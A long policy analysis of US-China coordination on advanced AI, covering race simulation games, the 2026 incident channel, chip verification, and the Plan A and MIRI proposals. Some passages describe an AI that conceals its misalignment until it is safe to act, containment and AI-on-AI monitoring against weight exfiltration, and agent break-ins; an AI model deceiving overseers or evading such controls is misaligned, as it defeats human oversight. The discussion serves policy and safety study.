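Defensive technology protects mainly against people who misuse AI. If the systems themselves are hard to control, more developers means more chances for a fatal mistake. More competition also raises the risk of the gradual takeover that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Many competing systems might restrain a rogue one, but only if most of them reliably acted in our interests, which is hard to ensure when the systems are hard to control.

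Naam and his critics disagree more about whether a model could by itself threaten extinction, and less about what would follow if it could. Buterin accepted that a model might pose such a threat. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed hardware that would let international bodies cut the world's AI computing power by at least 90% for a year or two at a critical time, if milder rules proved insufficient. Evidently, someone can want power to be widely distributed and still want a way to slow AI that several parties control together.

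Dispersal is also difficult to undo, because nobody can recall published weights. If nobody yet knows whether AI is hard to control, that permanence is a reason to build the defenses now and release the most capable weights more slowly. Countries can share vaccines, software patches and warnings about attacks under almost any policy.

### What happened in simulated races

Nobody has seen a race to superintelligence, so researchers have simulated one in games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of players represent the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling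 dice.

Companies usually raced each other, and they often neglected safety while telling governments how important it was. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. The danger was greatest when one side was about to win, as the argument about preventive war suggests. Often several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, so nobody won outright. If any of their systems was unsafe, the game ended badly for everyone.

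When players began negotiating near the end of a game, they usually failed to find terms both governments could accept. When they drafted a hurried agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, but usually at least one party with substantial research capacity defected. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, and were most likely when players recognized the problem early, built trust over several turns and included strong verification. The facilitators also came to think that an agreement must guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, because a state that fears for its survival may attack no matter how safe the AI is.

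In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the risks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote about it. Only 17 of the 43 games had completed reports. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, so "China" usually meant a Westerner's idea of China. Many players were training for careers in AI governance or already worked in the field. The designers also deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality.

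Some of the findings follow partly from the rules. Facilitators told players how easy it would be to break an agreement, and made it harder if the teams had put more effort into verification, so the games can't show that verification works. No team waited, which may be partly because players who lose go home unharmed and the game was about to end. Outside the games, OpenAI did scrap a release in 2026, though that model was much less powerful than the AI in the final turns.

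The results on late negotiation are more useful, because the rules didn't force players to put off negotiating until the end or to reject each other's terms. They make it plausible that governments which expect to negotiate once the danger is obvious will run out of time. But we can't infer from them how often this would happen, because the same few people ran every game, so even 43 failures would not be 43 independent pieces of evidence.

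### How the alternatives compare

The best alternative to an agreement depends on the kind of world, so advocates have to show that coordination is better than more than just one alternative. The table assumes countries pursue each alternative without a wider agreement.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control | AI stalls or takes effect slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing to win** | Very bad. Safety work has less time, and the winner may control nothing. | Benefits come early. The winner may do very well if its lead is decisive, but rivals may attack first or fall under its rule. | There is little to win, and secrecy and distrust make ordinary cooperation harder. |
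| **Deterrence** | Buys time while large projects are visible and vulnerable, at some risk of war. | May prevent domination, but delays the benefits and could cause a war over a harmless project. | Mostly unnecessary. Spying and false alarms remain a danger. |
| **Dispersal and defense** | Bad if any one developer can cause the disaster. Defenses help only against lesser harms. | Good protection against domination where defenders can keep up, and dangerous where attack is much cheaper. | Good. Defenses are useful anyway, and the models can do only limited harm. |

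## Whether an agreement can be reached and checked

Coordination can only be better than racing, deterrence or dispersal if countries can reach an agreement and tell whether the others are keeping to it. Many people who would welcome an agreement doubt that the United States and China will ever reach one. Those doubts don't settle whether governments should seek one, because even a small chance of success may justify the attempt if failure does little harm.

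### How likely success has to be

Some failures are harmless, as when talks end without a signature. Others leave a country exposed, as when it slows its own companies and its rival secretly doesn't. Suppose an agreement would be worth *B* to a country, seeking it costs *c* either way, and the attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Let *f* be the share of failures that leave the country exposed, and *L* what it then loses. The attempt is worth

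*sB* − (1 − *s*)*fL* − *c*

on average, which is positive when

*s* > (*c* + *fL*) / (*B* + *fL*)

If every failure is harmless, *f* is 0 and the required chance of success is just *c*/*B*.

The earlier worked example gives values for *B*. For someone who thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, cheap coordination was worth about 4.4 points more than racing, and costly coordination about 1.55 points more. If seeking either agreement loses 0.1 points and a failed attempt does no further harm, cheap coordination is worth seeking when its chance of success is above about 2%, and costly coordination when it is above about 6%.

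Suppose a costly agreement can fail in a way that leaves the country exposed, at a loss of 5 points. If one failure in five does this, the required chance of success rises from 6% to 43%. If every failure does, it rises to 78%. The risk that the other side will cheat is therefore a strong objection to a limit that one side might end up keeping alone, while doubt that the other side will ever agree is only a weak objection to seeking an incident channel.

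Governments have some control over *f*. A treaty that delays any slowdown until inspectors are in place on both sides fails harmlessly if the inspectors never arrive. A country that slows down first as a gesture, or gives up its chip export controls to get a signature, takes a bigger risk. *c* is also harder to estimate than the example suggests. Talks can make politicians complacent about defenses at home, but even failed talks can leave officials knowing whom to call.

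### The record so far

The first summit on AI safety was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it committed them to little more than further talks. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. The next two meetings were called the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in 2025, and the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in 2026. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement in Paris. None of the four summits created an enforceable duty. Their most useful result may be the government institutes for testing models that several countries founded around the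 time of the first two.

#### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two leading countries made a narrower arrangement in September 2026. They held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and announced the results after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for incidents. (The American text has "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one has "AI".)

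Taken literally, this requires each government to attend another meeting and have a way to contact the other, but not to report anything in particular. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

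Much will depend on how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

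Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems much better suited to accidents, because a government would deny launching an attack whether or not it had. A denial therefore means little without evidence, such as the records of the agent responsible.

#### What November added

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the next talks to cover methods of testing models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, the two agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

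This would be an agreed limit, but only Bessent has described it. No written statement from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech outlet also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader but less precise.

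The two governments set the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The latest accounts describe preparations rather than results. As late as three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

#### Everyone else

In September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI passes certain capability levels. The call is not binding and leaves those levels to later negotiation,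 according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign, Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports.

On the same day, the UN's independent scientific panel on AI reported on the Hugging Face incident. According to Lianhe Zaobao's summary, the panel concluded that traditional safeguards were failing and that the company had neglected basic security, though it didn't predict that people would lose control of AI. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, such as restricting the tools agents can use, recording what they do, and being able to cut them off. Governments and companies are free to ignore this advice, but because the panel belongs to neither Washington nor Beijing, it could help if the two disagree about how dangerous a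 system is.

Three years of diplomacy have produced a plan to discuss testing, one unwritten military limit, and the beginnings of an incident channel. No government has accepted a limit on how capable AI may become. This record suggests that stronger agreements are difficult, but it is weaker evidence about what governments would accept after a serious accident.

### What the parties want

Trump's statements on regulating AI seem to conflict. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That same week Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action,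 Bessent Says*. These statements could be consistent if he would accept national rules and understandings with Xi, but not an international regulator. His adviser David Sacks doubts that China would join a global agreement.

The administration also wants to stay ahead of China. Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

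Chinese officials speak more favorably of international rules. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should have a central role and that China was ready to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Yet China did not join the September call, which proposed that role for the UN. Its reasons aren't public, so its absence shows only that general support for UN governance doesn't guarantee support for a particular proposal.

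Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side then has a reason to wait, because the United States hopes to negotiate later from a bigger lead and China hopes to do so as an equal.

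Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the United States both to lead in AI and to cooperate with China. Long before he called for a slowdown, he supported export controls that keep the best chips from China. The two aims are compatible if the United States uses its lead to pause, but China has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it permanently in second place.

The AI talks also depend on trade relations, because they take place inside the trade consultations. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China has extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States only until 27 January, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A quarrel over tariffs could end the AI dialogue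 even if both sides still wanted it. The link does let negotiators offer minerals or tariff cuts in return for concessions on AI. But an incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, so the two governments would be safer separating it from the trade talks.

### Checking a limit on AI

Some agreements need little checking because each side would keep them anyway. If both governments fear that a machine might start a war by mistake, each has its own reason to keep a human involved. That self-interest matters because an inspector could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just pressed a button. The temptation to cheat comes from the desire for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

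A country may gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on AI capabilities. Most proposals for verifying such a limit focus on chips, because developers can copy code and ideas invisibly but need large numbers of specialized chips to train the most advanced models. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation, the two countries would control new chips, find the existing ones, move them all into data centers that both can inspect, and monitor what those data centers do.

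#### From the factory to the data center

New chips are the easiest part of an agreement to check. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, can make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check that they comply. Inspectors would have to count defective chips as well as sales, because a factory that makes 60 working chips out of every 100 but reports 50 could divert one working chip in six.

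Existing chips are scattered, but most are in data centers that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would look for the rest through the manufacturers' customer records.

The chips would then move to licensed sites, where inspectors could compare serial numbers with the factory records and watch for chips that leave. This would show who has the chips and where, but not how they are used. The new American rules on remote access illustrate the problem, since a Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country without owning them.

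#### Seeing what the chips compute

Inspectors therefore have to monitor workloads, and this is the least developed step. In one approach, each chip records at regular intervals a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer keeps a full log of the training, and inspectors rerun short, randomly chosen segments and check that the fingerprints match. If 1% of the segments break the rules and inspectors check 300, the chance that they miss every violation is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chips have to record the fingerprints themselves because a cheating developer would leave the forbidden work out of its own log.

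Training has become harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Developers once did nearly all their training by feeding a model huge amounts of text, which keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy in a recognizable way. They now also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. For much of that time, the model is running as it would for a customer.

Counting computation also doesn't account for more efficient methods. If a developer finds a way to get twice as much from each chip, it can exceed a capability limit without exceeding a limit on computing power. Inspectors would have to test the models too, so the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help with verification later, even though it doesn't restrict anyone now.

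Neither government will want the other to see its companies' secrets or its military work. Ideally, monitoring equipment would reveal only whether a workload is permitted, and both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. That equipment isn't ready. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to groups working on it, estimated that it was one to two years away. The two governments also haven't given each other's inspectors the right to enter a data center or agreed on which training runs to forbid. If they decided on a verified slowdown tomorrow, they would probably have to begin it without reliable checks or wait until at least the second half of 2027.

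### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips by finding the large data centers directly and using sales records to find the rest. Nobody has attempted such a search. Suppose 90% of chips are in data centers too big to hide. Investigators would then have to find 85% of the remaining chips to reach 98.5%. If they found only half of them, the total would be 95%, leaving 5% of all chips hidden instead of 1.5%.

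Sales records could well be worse than the estimate assumes. Smugglers don't keep honest records, and Mint reported that in November the American government was investigating an AI chip executive for possible smuggling. Bessent told CNBC that China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to import, because it is trying to build its own. The more chips China makes itself, the more American inspectors will have to depend on Chinese companies' records.

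Even 1.5% can be a lot of chips. A country with two million could hide 30,000, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 older chips. But matching a 2023 model is far from a decisive strategic advantage, which the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to gain.

An invented example shows what that estimate is sensitive to. Suppose reaching a decisive advantage takes as much computation as all of a country's chips could do in two months. The table shows how long the hidden chips would need, first if methods stay the same and then if methods improve steadily, doubling each chip's effective output every year.

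| Share of chips hidden | Methods stay the same | Methods improve |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5%** | 11 years | 3.1 years |
| **5%** | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

Improvements in methods shorten the time about as much as the larger hidden share of chips does. A secret project might struggle to invent better methods with so few chips, but it could copy published methods from the permitted projects or steal unpublished ones. Keeping algorithms secret would help limit this, but it also makes ordinary safety research harder.

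The other side has the whole of that time to discover the project. Verification only has to make cheating slow enough for someone to notice and respond. Suppose that informers, electricity records and spies together have a 30% chance each year of exposing a hidden project. The project would have about a 2% chance of staying hidden for 11 years, but a 34% chance for three. In the formula at the start of this section, that difference mainly affects *f*, the share of failures that leave a country exposed. So a modest improvement in verification could matter more than years of persuasion about the benefits of an agreement.

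### Two nuclear agreements and how they ended

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

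In this case, checking broke down years before the limits did. That was tolerable because each side could still watch the other's missile silos and submarine bases by satellite. AI has no good equivalent, since a satellite can find a data center and estimate its power use but can't detect what the chips are computing. If inspectors had to leave, each side would immediately lose most of its knowledge of the other's computing. An AI agreement should therefore treat refusing inspections as a violation in itself and specify in advance how the other side may respond.

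The agreement with Iran failed differently. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. The limits were meant to give other countries about a year's warning, instead of two or three months, if Iran tried to produce enough material for a bomb. International inspectors monitored Iran's enrichment plants, its uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Counting AI chips at the factory would follow the same principle of monitoring the supply of equipment as well as its use.

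Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its main commitments when Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Better verification wouldn't have saved the deal, because the United States left over terms its new president thought were bad, not over a detected violation. No Senate-ratified treaty constrained him. An understanding that exists only in a cabinet member's account of a conversation would be even easier to abandon.

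How long an agreement needs to last therefore affects which kind is worth seeking. Suppose an agreement is useful only if it lasts ten years, because safety researchers need that long. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting. If the yearly chance is 30%, which would be unsurprising for a deal that depends on who is president, it has only about a 3% chance. An incident channel can be useful sooner, because a warning could prevent a crisis in the first year even if the channel closes in the second.

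## Which forms of coordination hold up across the possibilities

An agreement that may last only a few years has to be useful quickly. Because governments must sign it before they know what kind of world they are in, it should also do little harm if they guess wrong. The table ranks the forms of coordination roughly from weakest to strongest. It separates narrow limits from broad ones, and short slowdowns from long ones, because their effects differ so much. The last column shows how likely someone must think a hard-to-control world is for each measure to be worth having.

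| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control and brings abundance | AI stalls or takes effect slowly | Belief in a hard world needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Helps a little. Governments hear about accidents, but development continues at full speed. | May prevent a crisis over an unexplained attack, and gives up almost nothing. | Useful immediately, since existing agents already cause incidents. | Almost none |
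| **Shared tests** | Help governments agree on the danger before they negotiate limits. | Cost money and favor large companies, but may show that limits are unnecessary. | Speed up adoption, because buyers can rely on foreign results. | Very little |
| **Narrow limits, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch** | Close one route to disaster and leave the others open. | Make war by mistake less likely, and cost companies almost nothing. | As useful as in the other worlds. | Very little |
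| **Short triggered pause** | Could help a lot if it starts in time and a few months of safety work make a difference. | Delays the benefits by months. | Never starts, so only the preparation is wasted. | Modest |
| **Rising ceiling on capability** | Buys years for safety work, but could make a later race faster if it collapses. | Delays the most powerful systems, though it may also prevent domination. | Restrains almost nobody, but leaves intrusive inspections in place. | Strong, or a strong fear of domination |
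| **Open-ended halt** | Buys the most time, if it lasts. | Gives up the most. | Gives up less, because there was less to gain. | Very strong |
| **Joint project** | Ends the race, but one bad decision could ruin everyone. | Prevents domination or creates it, depending on who is in charge. | Replaces useful competition with a monopoly. | Strong, plus trust in whoever runs it |

Incident channels, shared tests and narrow limits rank high because much of their value doesn't depend on AI being hard to control. They are at least as good as uncoordinated development in almost every scenario, but they would do the least to prevent a catastrophe if AI is very dangerous. A government that adopted only these measures would still be in something close to a race.

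Countries can have both an incident channel and a ceiling, so a stronger measure should be judged by what it would add to the weaker ones. If it gains ten times as much in a hard world as it loses in the others, it is worth adding when the chance of a hard world is above one in eleven. Few strong measures have such a favorable ratio. The joint project is unusual because the case for it depends at least as much on how decisive a lead would be as on how hard AI is to control.

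### A short pause when AI speeds up AI research

Suppose the United States and China agree that once AI makes AI research several times faster, both will stop training more capable models for six months. This is close to Bostrom's advice to go quickly now and pause late. Companies could keep serving customers during the pause. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested a domestic rule that would make such a pause easier to arrange. Companies would have to use, say, 80% of their computing power for customers and could use only 20% for research and development. Governments that already enforced such a rule could begin a pause by lowering the research share.

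The pause is worthwhile only if six months of safety work reduces the risk of extinction. At the rates Bostrom assumed, it would remove about a third of the risk. By the earlier estimate of deaths from delay, 0.375% of the people alive today would be lost in six months, so the pause would break even for people alive today if the initial extinction risk were about 1.1%. If six months removed only a twentieth of the risk, the initial risk would have to be 7.5% for the pause to break even.

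Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year, and thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. His main reason is that a capable, misaligned AI might realize it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers couldn't fix such a fault by testing and correcting, because their tests wouldn't reveal it. If he is right, a short pause could reassure everyone while barely reducing the danger.

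The pause also needs a trigger that both sides can measure. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. If the trigger had been a doubling, the two governments could have cited that study to support opposite conclusions. The study also took 11 weeks. If research were going five times as fast as usual, developers would make more than a year's ordinary progress in that time, so evaluators would have to be inside the companies already, measuring continuously.

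A deeper problem is that research can be fast without AI being dangerous. If AI improves very fast and is easy to control, the pause starts anyway and delays cures for no good reason. The trigger protects people who expect this outcome much less than it protects skeptics who expect AI to stall. If the skeptics are right, the pause never starts and they lose almost nothing. The trigger would also miss dangers that don't involve faster research, including the break-ins of 2026.

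### Plan A: ten years instead of six months

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, allows far more time. It sets out Plan A, the proposal whose chip inspections the previous section described, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without an agreement, but under Plan A the United States and China delay it until 2040.

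A new American president makes the deal around 2029, and the inspections are in place by 2030. In the early 2030s, private companies keep training better models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at about the level of top human experts and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people have become very confident in the AIs, governments hand them final control over things like nuclear weapons while humans continue to make policy, and superintelligence follows.

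Buying time is one of the plan's four principles. A second is that companies must publish nearly all their research, or "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*. A third is that many companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. The fourth is that if the deal collapses, things should return roughly to how they were before it. The plan includes a drastic measure, described below, to try to guarantee this.

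During the hold, the plan relies on containing the AIs rather than assuming they are trustworthy, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Connections out of the data centers are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each model does and refer anything suspicious to people. The authors don't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the plan calls for stopping before one is built.

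Even with this slowdown, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year, partly because unequal growth would be dangerous. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in a decade. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Some people sympathetic to the plan find this part the hardest to believe.

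Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends it because he thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on us. If the risk is 50% without the plan and 15% with it, a 10% chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 3.5 percentage points. That would be a large reduction for a policy proposal, but someone who puts the risk without the plan at 5% would expect a far smaller reduction, if any.

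### What Plan A assumes about the world

Plan A depends on alignment being too hard to solve in a few months but solvable in a decade of work with expert-level AIs. A critic makes this point, and Zvi Mowshowitz accepts it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review that defends the plan against many objections without endorsing it.

If alignment is easy, the decade-long delay is mostly unnecessary. But people would lose less than that suggests, because they would have expert-level AI from the mid-2030s and could get new medicines without waiting for superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the scenario's text, argues that Plan A would cure cancer sooner than most accelerationists expect a cure.

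If alignment is extremely hard, Plan A lets the hold continue indefinitely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that people would extend it that way. He expects humans and AIs working together to reach wrong answers and carry on. But he doesn't regard trying Plan A as hopeless, because he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

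Plan A is hard to defend if superintelligence isn't coming. A ceiling that no company can reach does no harm by itself, but countries would have moved their data centers abroad, opened them to a rival's inspectors and restricted open models for very little benefit. Mowshowitz says adopting the plan would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence weren't going to arrive before 2050. If he is right, Plan A doesn't dominate less restrictive policies.

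### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson makes the most developed criticism of Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back new algorithms but lets the supply of chips grow. By his reading of Plan A's figures, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI improves AI) about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5², or 25, times as fast as without the plan. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and what would have taken a year could take less than a day.

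Companies would also know about powerful techniques that regulators had banned, because all research is public. A cheat could simply start using them.

How much the possibility of collapse matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create a new danger. So the possibility of collapse should worry people with moderate estimates of the risk much more than people who think extinction is almost certain.

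A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the speeds because some research steps, such as an experiment that has to run for a week, take the same time however many chips are available. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but even a tenth of the estimated acceleration would fit a year of research into six days, which is far too fast for a government to respond.

The plan's safeguard against this problem is mutually assured compute destruction, which is related to the deterrence that Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed. America would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the new hardware, leaving both roughly where they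 started.

Davidson doubts that this would work. The victim might need days to detect the violation and more days to act, and by then the explosion could be over, or the cheat could have copied its models elsewhere. He is most worried that the victim wouldn't act at all. The fear of retaliation that prevents a first strike under nuclear deterrence would here prevent the punishment, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that the rival could use to rebuild, and by the late 2030s these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

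He suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the punishment without human approval. That might make the threat credible, but a false alarm would be catastrophic, and the arrangement would contradict the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

He would rather stop the growth in computing power first and let software improve slowly. But smaller models may have to reason in a numerical code that people can't read, while larger models of the same ability can reason in readable words. Software is also easier to steal. However, countries that start this way can add chips later if they need them, whereas nobody will want to destroy valuable data centers once they exist. This is a strong argument when so much is unknown. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan rated a similar variant, with tight limits on computing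 power, among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

Davidson also objects that the plan would help China. Before the deal, America has about ten times China's computing power. By 2040 it would have less than twice as much, and America's algorithms would also be public. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race. Davidson considers this objection far from decisive, because he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination.

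### Who decides, and who is watching

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for detailing how countries could destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem with this, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi gives in. The critic asks why any country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without better procedures for resolving disagreements.

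The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They also think that transparency and mutual vulnerability are an improvement even if governments have to improvise in each case. That is true compared with a race between superpowers, but less obvious compared with a modest agreement on tests and incidents, under which neither country could cripple the other.

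The same critic doubts that China would feel a need for the deal. America's lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The authors concede that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but add that America would then have more reason to.

There is also a serious dispute about surveillance. If most work comes to depend on AI, whoever can read what people type into it can read almost everything. Under Plan A, AI companies would keep no records of some conversations. But according to the critic, the plan would allow this for at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing, compared with 100 billion for services with no such protection, or one chip for every million. A middle category with partial protection would get one for every thousand.

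Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a broader version of this objection. He thinks the plan would give governments the tools of repression, and he prefers that societies proceed by trial and error, with precautions for a few specific risks such as biological weapons. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already see into data centers and commandeer companies if it chooses, and that the plan would let the public and foreign governments see what that government was doing. The response also says that ten extra years would leave more room for trial and error.

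The plan's proponents are probably right that publishing how companies train AI would make some abuses harder. But publishing research doesn't protect anyone's private conversations, and a government that wanted to read them could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal. The proponents told the earlier critic that the plan would still work fairly well with much more privacy and without a ban on open models. If so, negotiators should start from that version.

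They may not need the whole package anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves, and that even partial versions would be good. Kokotajlo now favors regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He expects this to slow AI development in both countries, since Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances.

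### The MIRI draft: stop, possibly for decades

Researchers at MIRI, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

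The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, well below most estimates for GPT-4, and requires monitoring above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be registered. At realistic efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the banned level, so an unregistered cluster could do little harm with current methods. Because better methods would change that, the draft also bans research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Plan A, by contrast, calls for nearly all research to be published.

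The case for the draft rests on three beliefs: that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably be fatal, that no milder agreement would be enough, and that governments can sustain a halt for as long as safety requires.

If the first is wrong, the loss is enormous, and the draft itself acknowledges that a halt has serious downsides. By the simple estimate of deaths from delay, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by 15 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. For someone who gave all future generations combined ten times the weight of the present one, a cut of about 1.4 points would be enough. So a person with moderate fears could support the draft, but only if they cared a great deal about future generations.

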